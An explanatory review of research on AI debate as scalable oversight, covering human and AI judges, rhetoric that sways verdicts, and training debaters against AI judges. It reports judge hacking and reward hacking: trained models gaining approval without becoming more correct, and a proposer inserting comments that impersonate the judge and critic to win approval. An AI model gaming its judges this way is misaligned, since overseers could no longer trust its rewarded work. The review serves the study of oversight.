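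Better AI debaters soon reproduced the result found with human debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. Human judges were right in 88 per cent of debates and 78 per cent of consultancies. When they saw only the question and the two possible answers, they were right 60 per cent of the time.

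Because the story was hidden from the judges, they could do little more than guess before the debate and had a lot to learn from it. The story also supplied evidence that neither side could fake, like the laboratory report in the filter example. To test how much this evidence mattered, Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge debates that contained only arguments, only quotes, or both. The judge did worst with arguments alone and best with quotes alone, because any prose gave the dishonest debater a chance to explain the evidence away. Human judges probably behave similarly, since 81 per cent of those who replied to a survey said they relied mostly on quotes.

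If judges rely mostly on quotes, an opponent helps mainly by finding the ones a liar would leave out. The judges' mistakes in this experiment support this. When they wrongly believed a consultant, it was usually because they had failed to get the decisive passage out of it, however many questions they asked. When they made mistakes in debates, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen poor quotes.

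Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can present verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who had never read the original could not tell.

Debate can beat consultancy by 10 points and still do worse than simply asking a good model. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which Michael and colleagues describe as a worst case, while an ordinary AI model might be right far more often.

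### Judges who have already made up their minds

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have opinions to defend, unlike a story they have never read. The researchers recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge factual claims before and after a debate or consultancy. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and was given reference sources to cite.

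People with mainstream views did not always answer correctly. For example, someone who believes in masks might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Both groups' initial answers were right a little over 60 per cent of the time.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancies. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose by 6.9 points after debates and fell by 7.5 after consultancies. Sceptics improved after both and ended 4.7 points higher after debates than after consultancies, but this gap was not statistically significant.

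Rebuttal in this case mostly kept people from being talked out of the right answer. The benefit was clearest among mainstream judges who were right at the start. When a lone consultant argued against them, 60 per cent gave up their answer, compared with only about 13 per cent in a debate, where someone also always argued for the wrong answer.

Debate corrected 61.5 per cent of the wrong answers that judges had held with low confidence, but only 33.3 per cent of those they had held with high confidence. Consultancy corrected slightly more of the high-confidence wrong answers, 41.9 per cent, though that difference too could be due to chance.

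### Unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a paper by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues accepted at NeurIPS 2026, tested whether debate still helps without hidden text or certified quotes. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated from their own knowledge, in three rounds of up to 100 words each.

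Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have or have not built supersonic aircraft. About half chose the true statement ("grounded" judges) and half chose the false one ("erroneous" judges). They then chose between two more specific statements. In the supersonic case, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. After the debate they chose again. The researchers told them not to look anything up, so they had to choose between two confident speakers, as jurors do with opposing expert witnesses.

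| Judges in the study by Carro and colleagues | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 people, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| 80 people, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| 72 groups of three people, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| The same groups, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
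| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The main result comes from 92 of the 507 participants. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. That is a clear improvement, but 57.6 per cent ended up choosing the right statement. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 47 to 68 per cent, so they may have done little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

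Erroneous judges, who had started with a false picture of the topic, improved from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent accuracy, so they were still wrong more often than right after the debate. Grounded judges improved from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent. Neither change was significant on its own.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, because the figure is almost the same as in the main experiment. But the figure was not significantly better than chance, and the margin of error on the comparison was about 14 points.

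The rules may also have made lying harder than usual. Each debater had to defend the general statement behind its specific one, so the dishonest debater had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and its opponent could cite Concorde. An AI system that chose its own lies would probably pick ones that were harder to expose.

#### Confidence and voting

Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4 on a scale from 0 to 100 without making them more accurate. In debates, confidence rose less, from 58.2 to 67.9, and accuracy also rose.

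People's confidence after a debate was a useful guide to whether their verdicts were correct. Carro and colleagues combined the main debate group with people who had read debates before discussing them. Of their verdicts, 61.3 per cent were correct, rising to 74.0 per cent among those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0 per cent and left 27.6 per cent of the verdicts. People who were less confident before the debate improved about four points more than the others, but this difference was not significant.

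The researchers calculated the voting results after the experiment by putting people who had judged the same debate into groups of three and working out how each group would have voted. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy for human judges, 65.3 per cent, but only two more of the 72 groups were correct than with a simple majority vote.

Voting did not remove shared errors. After the debate, a group's weighted vote was right 86.1 per cent of the time when most members had started with the true general belief, but 44.4 per cent of the time when most had started with the false one. Voting had worked better for Khan and colleagues, whose judges had no earlier opinion of the story. Combining up to six verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy there from 88 per cent to at least 95 per cent.

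Discussing the debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, accuracy was 63.0 per cent after the debate and 62.2 per cent after the discussion. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, not a significant change.

#### The same debates before AI judges

AI models gave mixed results as judges. GPT-5.2 was the only one of five proprietary models to improve significantly without instructions about what to believe. Gemini 3 Flash also improved, from 92.9 to 96.0 per cent, but not significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 got significantly worse after consultancies. It also got worse after debates, but this could be chance. All three small open models lost accuracy after debates, but only Gemma-3-4B's loss was significant.

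Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models had probably learned the facts in training. These models were already right about 85 per cent of the time or more, so a debate could teach them little but could still mislead them. The small models may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, without hidden information, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

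To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers also instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o's from 53.8 to 60.9. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, but it rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with true beliefs and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 with false ones. The debates seem to have reinforced whichever belief the model was told to hold.

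Discussing the debate raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of AI judges from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent when the judges were drawn from different models, but slightly lowered it when all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

In all these experiments, the debaters mostly argued in their default style or in the one that an AI model found most persuasive. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, deliberately changed the style instead. In their debates about four short detective stories with known solutions, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same facts and could not invent any.

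The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways. They put a favourable point early to influence how people read the rest (anchoring), or they added length, technical jargon or logical fallacies. They did this equally often for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. Including the unaltered versions, there were 68 debates, and each of 369 people judged one.

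On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2. Both sides received the same treatment, so this measures the effect of style separately from the effect of being right. The estimates for individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, because far fewer people judged each kind.

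Before showing a manipulated debate to people, Liu and colleagues tested it on six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. Because the 8.6 points come from manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, the figure is a poor guide to how much style matters in an ordinary debate. It may be a better guide to what a debater could achieve after practising on AI judges.

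People were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the order was fixed for each story. That debater spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. The researchers had also picked as the innocent suspect whichever one earlier readers of the story had most often blamed.

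The experiment shows that style can change people's verdicts within a debate. It cannot show whether those people would have been better off without one, because it did not include a consultancy or ask people to judge the stories without a debate.

### How better verdicts can still reward rhetoric

There is no contradiction between these results and the gains in accuracy. Suppose that a judge sides with the honest debater 60 per cent of the time when both speak plainly, and that rhetoric is worth 9 points to whoever uses it. If the effects simply add up, the honest debater wins this often:

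| | Dishonest debater speaks plainly | Dishonest debater uses rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater speaks plainly | 60% | 51% |
| Honest debater uses rhetoric | 69% | 60% |

Each debater gains 9 points from rhetoric, whatever the other does. If they are rewarded for winning, both will learn to use it, and the two effects will cancel out. The judge will still be right 60 per cent of the time, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would not notice the change.

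In this example, an honest debater wins 20 percentage points more often than a dishonest one with the same style, so a system free to choose its answer should pick the true one and then add rhetoric. The dishonest side wins more than half the time only if its rhetoric gains it over 10 points more than its opponent's does. That could happen if the true answer is complicated and the false one makes a better story. Rhetoric can also lower accuracy when both sides use it equally, if it takes up space they would otherwise use for evidence.

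Whether more persuasive arguments lead judges to the truth depends on the easiest way to become more persuasive. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, selecting more persuasive arguments made an AI judge more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The stronger debaters used more verified quotes, and the honest side had better quotes available. In the detective debates, debaters could not introduce new evidence in their rebuttals, so style was one of the few things they could improve. Even there, evidence seems to have helped the people who paid attention to it. Those who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons.

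An opponent might also be able to expose manipulative rhetoric. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael was asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to manipulate. He replied that one has to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation, helped by rules that let the judge disregard anyone arguing in bad faith.

The opponents in the detective debates had no chance to respond to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's turns, so the other side's rebuttal answered an original version that the judge never saw. Only 88 people, about 30 per cent of those asked, correctly identified the manipulated side unaided. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, while the others chose it 63 per cent of the time. The 88 may just have been more careful readers, but a warning from the opponent might have protected the others.

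## AI debates judged by weaker AI models

Many researchers replace the human judge with an AI model weaker than the debaters, as a stand-in for a person supervising systems more capable than any human. The model is cheap enough to judge thousands of debates, and researchers can change the gap in ability by swapping models. The substitution is imperfect, since the debates that helped people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had mixed effects on AI judges.

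*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended this method from one reading task to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task.

Debate compared less favourably with a judge answering alone. On three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. Debate then helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all of them did better still when they read the article themselves. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 improved with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not change significantly, and the weakest and strongest judges, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was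 too weak to learn from the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to learn because it was judging copies of itself.

In other cases, a system argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. A lone consultant was about as convincing when its answer was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also a few more of the right ones.

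More capable models were generally better judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) also found that judges' success rose with their general ability in debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., May 2026) investigated when debate helps a weak judge that can see all the evidence. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution, decides whether it agrees, and explains its position. Both copies make further speeches, and then a weaker model, the judge, rules the solution right or wrong.

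In open consultancy, the comparison condition, the proposer writes the same solution and defends it without a critic. Neither condition forces a system to defend an answer it would rate as wrong, so consultancy is a stronger baseline here than in most earlier experiments.

The problems were 976 programming competition tasks and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. A programming solution counts as right if it passes hidden tests. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and must produce the exact grid that follows from it.

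The researchers needed reliable answer keys because errors in the answer key had undermined their earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. After debates, judges had approved 90 per cent of the programs labelled wrong, compared with 30 per cent when they saw only the program. Many of these programs were actually correct. One task asked for a series of dates with both endpoints included, which gives ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only a list of nine.

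### Measuring the gain

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 instead of simple accuracy, because a judge that approves nearly everything can look accurate when most solutions are right. For each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong", the F1 score is

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of solutions that correctly receive the verdict, b is the number that receive it by mistake, and c is the number that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

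Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves all 100 is 70 per cent accurate. Its F1 score is 0.82 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.41. Another judge approves 52 of the 70 right solutions and rejects 18 of the 30 wrong ones. It is also 70 per cent accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.78 and 0.55, and its macro-F1 is 0.66.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points (95% interval) |
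|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

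Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points. The low end comes from the larger Qwen pairing, whose gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The other two pairings showed no measurable gain, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

In the three successful pairings, judges' approval rate for wrong solutions was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower after debates, and they rejected about as many right solutions as before. Approving wrong solutions matters most if the verdicts serve as rewards in training, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces the faulty reasoning behind it. Claude Opus 4.5 instead tended to reject right answers to puzzles it could not solve itself when it saw only a solution. Adding the critic's first message raised its approval of right answers by 33 points.

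Another debate researcher pointed out that a judge guessing without looking at the solutions can get a higher macro-F1 score by dividing its verdicts more evenly. Consultancy encourages judges to approve, so it might score badly for that reason alone. The team replied that this effect accounted for only about one point in the larger Qwen pairing, by their calculation. Simple accuracy had also risen in all three successful pairings, by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points.

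### Checking the critic or taking its word

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is from the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

The debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so this was not enough for debate to succeed. The two unsuccessful pairings differed from the others in that the critic had little or no advantage over the judge. It was slightly worse in the gpt-oss pairing and 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing.

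A judge can reliably tell a real flaw from a spurious one only if it checks the critic's claim instead of just summarising it. Suppose a critic says that a program fails when its input is an empty list. A judge that checks will trace what the program does with an empty list, while a judge that summarises will note the concern and then decide which speaker seems more credible.

The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, the judge had done this in 91 to 100 per cent of the verdicts it gave after seeing a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 per cent of its verdicts after consultancies but only 31 per cent after full debates. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67 to 53 per cent. These two judges apparently relied on the critic's opinion instead of working through the problem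 themselves.

Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models. With only five pairings, any of these differences could explain the result.

Even judges that checked the critic's claims performed about as well as the critic, with macro-F1 scores within three points of the critic's. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, meaning the share of cases it classified correctly, fell from 88 per cent when the critic was right to 47 per cent when the critic was wrong. Some of the fall must reflect harder problems, since those are the ones critics get wrong. But the judge and critic also came from the same model family and may have been prone to the same errors, so checking the critic's claims may not protect a judge from a mistake it would have made itself.

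The size of the gain also depended on how badly the judge did without a critic. In the programming debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers replaced the smaller judge with another copy of the debaters' model and tried both judges with simpler instructions.

| What the judge read | Smaller judge, original instructions | Smaller judge, simpler instructions | Larger judge, original instructions | Larger judge, simpler instructions |
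|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Solution and proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Solution and critic's first message | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

Scores with a critic hardly change across the table. Scores without a critic rise as the judge or its instructions improve, and debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks from 14.0 points to a statistically insignificant 1.9. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. The smaller judge seems to have responded by overruling correct solutions, so about half of the original gain came from the critic correcting a problem the instructions caused.

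### Longer debates and willing critics

The last two rows of the table also show that continuing the debate after the critic's first message made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

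Rebuttal still helps, because the critic's first message produced the whole gain and is itself a rebuttal whenever it disputes the solution. More argument from the proposer's side could not replace it. When two consultants each wrote and defended their own solution, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smallest one got worse. For judging a finished answer, one critique is therefore nearly as good as a full debate and takes fewer messages, though later rounds might still matter during training.

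Later speeches may add little because the debaters did not have to narrow the dispute. The theoretical protocols require debaters to divide a claim until the judge can settle what remains, whereas these debaters could write whatever they liked. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this looser style of debate.

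The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also objected that a critic free to agree is not an adversary, and saw the format as an elaborate way of grading answers that does not test what happens when two systems have opposed interests. The team accepted that the format was not adversarial but considered it the fairest match for open consultancy. For future training, they proposed giving the two systems opposite rewards only when they disagree. If the systems agreed, neither would gain, and both would lose if the answer was wrong.

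These results are limited evidence about competition, because the critics were not rewarded for winning and so had no incentive to invent flaws. When they made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions. A critic rewarded for every solution the judge rejected might produce spurious critiques. The experiment shows that a second opinion from a better-informed model helps a weak judge, but it does not show that the judge can withstand a critic that is trying to mislead it.

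### When an explanation does the misleading

Elasky and colleagues later added competition mathematics, where reading the proposer's defence of its own solution made judging considerably worse. The larger Qwen judge had a macro-F1 of 0.64 when it saw only the solution, 0.54 when it also read the defence (consultancy) and 0.69 after a full debate. About two thirds of debate's advantage over consultancy therefore came from reversing the harm done by the defence. For the gpt-oss judge, the three scores were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.75, so debate only restored the score it had achieved from the solution alone.

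Cai, Wang and colleagues measured this effect directly in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026). They showed 14 AI models images, including medical scans and charts, each with a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They changed only the explanation that came with the answer.

Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers on average. With an ordinary justification, they rejected 29.7 per cent. They rejected 28.6 per cent when they saw the step-by-step reasoning that had produced the answer, and 29.9 per cent when they read arguments written with one of 41 persuasion techniques. The persuasion techniques therefore had no more effect than an ordinary justification that sounded reasonable.

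The explanations also made judges less likely to reject right answers, by 10.7 to 11.6 percentage points. The judges became more willing to accept any answer, but their ability to tell right from wrong did not clearly change. Most of this effect doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points because the additional right answers the judges accepted almost offset the additional wrong ones.

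The content of the explanation mattered. Generic text with no specific support for the answer made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

Knowing the subject helped the other judges but did not fully protect them. On a set of easy questions, the judges were right 93.2 per cent of the time when answering for themselves. They rejected 84 per cent of deliberately wrong answers to these questions when the answers came without an explanation, and 77 per cent when they came with a persuasive one. Telling judges to be cautious, or to solve the problem before judging, improved the average, but the effect varied widely between models. The instruction to be cautious raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7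 points and lowered another's by 1.0.

These tests resemble consultancy because nobody argued against the answers. A critic that explained just as plausibly why an answer was wrong might make the judge cautious again, which fits the drop in wrongly approved solutions that Elasky and colleagues observed. The critic might also make the judge reject right answers for equally poor reasons.

### Protection for a judge that cannot learn

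Another 2026 experiment tested whether an opponent does more than protect a judge from misleading evidence. It used a rebuilt version of the 2018 pixel game, with a small neural network as the judge that sees only 4 of an image's 36 cells. In consultancy, an agent sees the whole image, says what the image shows, such as a digit or an item of clothing, and chooses all four cells. In the simplest debate, the agent chooses two cells and an opponent chooses the other two to make the judge doubt the agent's claim.

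The agents were search programs that could calculate how the judge would respond to each selection. The researchers varied the agents' strength with a method called quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from its best few options instead of always taking the best one. At the weakest setting, it picks at random from all its options.

The first judge was trained on randomly chosen cells and did not change during the experiment. With this judge, stronger consultants were less truthful. A perfect consultant looks among the 58,905 possible sets of four cells for the one that makes the judge most confident in any label, true or false. If four unusual cells make the judge most confident that a 4 is a 9, the consultant will say 9. Across six image datasets, perfect consultants named the right label 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points less often than consultants that chose cells at random.

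Accuracy in debate stayed roughly flat as both agents grew stronger, because the opponent could reveal cells that contradicted a false label. At full strength, the agent in a debate was right 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than a consultant that chose which cells to reveal. But debate was never more than 2.9 points more accurate than a consultant with randomly chosen cells. That consultant names the label that the judge finds most likely on average across all possible selections. The opponent helped mainly by preventing the agent from exploiting the judge, and random selection prevented that almost as well.

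The researchers then trained judges on the cells that the agents actually chose, to teach them to recognise misleading selections, and the difference largely vanished. When the judge could also see the agent's claim, consultants named the right digit 94.4 per cent of the time, and agents in two-turn debates did so 93.4 to 94.1 per cent of the time. Agents in four-turn debates did worse, at 88 to 89 per cent. The judge had learned to accept most claims but to reject enough of them that lying was a poor strategy. Hiding which agent had chosen which cells had little effect on the judge's accuracy.

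In the 2018 theory, the opponent helps a weak judge decide questions it couldn't decide alone. In this game, the opponent instead kept the judge's weaknesses from being exploited, and it became largely unnecessary once training had removed them. Protection against judge hacking therefore explains debate's advantage here better than complexity theory does.

One version of the game also illustrates the objection to letting critics agree. Both agents named a label before revealing any cells, and the judge saw only the cells. The second agent often named the same label as the first, and then neither had any reason to reveal informative evidence. The judge then identified about 58 per cent of digits, slightly fewer than the 61 per cent an ordinary judge could identify from random cells.

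Human judges are probably closer to the fixed judge than to the trained one, because people cannot practise on many thousands of debates and correct every bias that the debaters exploit. They would therefore still benefit from an opponent's protection. The game also lacked verbal argument, which might let a weak judge use reasoning that the debaters have already done. Random evidence works unusually well for simple images. Four random lines from a novel would rarely answer a question about its plot, so an opponent that finds the right lines can contribute much more, as in the debates about hidden stories.

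## Training AI systems to win debates

The 2018 proposal was to train AI systems through debate, but in most of the experiments described so far the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. A flawed judge is a bigger problem in training, because a debater that argues thousands of times and changes in response to the verdicts will probably find a flaw that it might miss in a single debate.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores for mathematics problems can come from an answer key. Most other work has no answer key, so developers often have a second AI model judge the attempts, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model in training learns whatever the judge rewards. It may learn to do better work, but it may also learn judge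 hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

### More convincing answers that are no more correct

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small language model solve school arithmetic problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the kinds of answers it had approved. After training, the model approved 94 per cent of its answers to new problems, up from 72 per cent, but its accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without its usual step-by-step reasoning.

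Low accuracy leaves more room for this kind of inflation. If a is the share of answers that are right, p the share of wrong answers the judge approves and m the share of right answers it rejects, the approval rate exceeds the accuracy by

(1 − a)p − am

A model's approval rate can exceed its accuracy, a, by at most 1 − a. A model that is right 20 per cent of the time can therefore have an approval rate up to 80 points above its accuracy, and the gap for Zhou's model reached 74 points. When the model reasoned step by step and was right 84 per cent of the time, the limit was 16 points and the gap was 9.

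The new wrong answers were shorter and cleaner than the old ones and contained no obvious tricks, but their arithmetic was still wrong. They also fooled judges that had no part in the training. A panel of models from three companies, which approved an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 55 per cent after it.

One defence was to make the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, which cut its approval rate for wrong answers from 71.9 to 1.2 per cent. Such a judge approves a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake itself. But this defence requires a judge that can solve the problem, and people want debate mainly for problems the judge can't solve.

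Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against various judges, in 12 model-judge pairings. The judges' approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. In one approved answer, the model added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41, though every other step was correct.

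Approval of wrong answers tended to rise latest and least among the judges that were best at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. Wang measured each judge's rise as a share of the largest possible rise. With the smaller of his two models, this was 98 per cent for a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, 82 per cent for one with 3 billion and 37 per cent for one with 7 billion, all from the same family. Judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from two other families reached 67 and 85 per cent, so size alone did not reliably predict the rise.

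Alternatively, a judge's lead over the model being trained may matter more than the judge's own ability. Wang found some evidence against this explanation. A judge 6.3 times the size of its model failed about 3.5 times sooner than a more capable judge 4.9 times the size of its model. But 12 pairings of judge and model were too few to formally distinguish the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than the model it assessed.

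### Rewarding a critic for the proposer's losses

Debate adds a critic that gains whatever the proposer loses. If the proposer's reward is its share s of the judge's votes, the critic's reward is 1 − s. Suppose the proposer learns that a confident tone makes the judge overlook gaps in a proof. Nothing in the training discourages this without a critic, but a critic can win those votes back by pointing out the gaps. The critic should therefore learn to do so, and the confident tone should stop helping the proposer.

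Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show experimentally that such training can make a judge more accurate. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to debate a copy of itself, defending assigned answers to questions about stories that the judge could not see. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the training. Training consultants in the same way did not improve accuracy.

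The debaters learned to quote 96 per cent more words from the story, while the consultants learned to quote less and repeat themselves. Yet the debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77 per cent after debates and 75 per cent when the judge read two opposing consultants who had never seen each other's arguments.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate training without hidden evidence or assigned answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

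One model played both the proposer, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which wrote a short objection to a solution. Each role's reasoning was hidden from the judge and the opponent. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run where it replaced the judge.

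Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent with the judge alone, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent with the answer key. Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the key (2.1 of 4.7 points). This estimate is based on three runs without a critic, four with one and only one with the key. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

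The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so wouldn't know when to stop training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth for much longer. But accuracy took longer to peak with debate, partly because only half of the training went into writing solutions.

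### What the proposer and critic learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic and approved the proposer's work. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. During the same training, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

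One of the problems concerned a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Letters 1 to 9 arrive in order during the day, and by lunch letter 8 is done. The question was how many typing orders are possible for the letters still to be typed after lunch. The proposer answered 128, one for each set of earlier letters that might still be on the pile, and assumed that letter 9 is always typed next. The proposer also wrote in its solution that the critic couldn't find any flaws, though no critic took part, and that the judge would find the argument easy to follow. The judge retraced the argument and approved it.

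If k earlier letters remain, the secretary may already have typed letter 9 or may type it at any of k + 1 points among the others, so there are k + 2 possible orders. Adding these up over every possible set of remaining earlier letters gives the right answer, 704. A critic could have refuted the proposer's answer with one sentence about letter 9.

In the debates, the proposer did not develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic often found real gaps. In one case, the proposer claimed that an expression reached its minimum at a particular value, and the critic explained in fewer than 100 words that no three positive numbers could produce that value. But the critic also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, for example over whether a number had to be real. These quibbles sometimes won it a vote or two but rarely a majority.

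The critic was originally instructed to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Instructing it to make the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour. This is unsurprising, because the critic gets no reward for persuading the judge to approve a solution.

Kenton and colleagues also told some proposers to give convincing wrong answers, but training on the reward brought their accuracy back to roughly the usual peak. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way for them to win than following the instruction.

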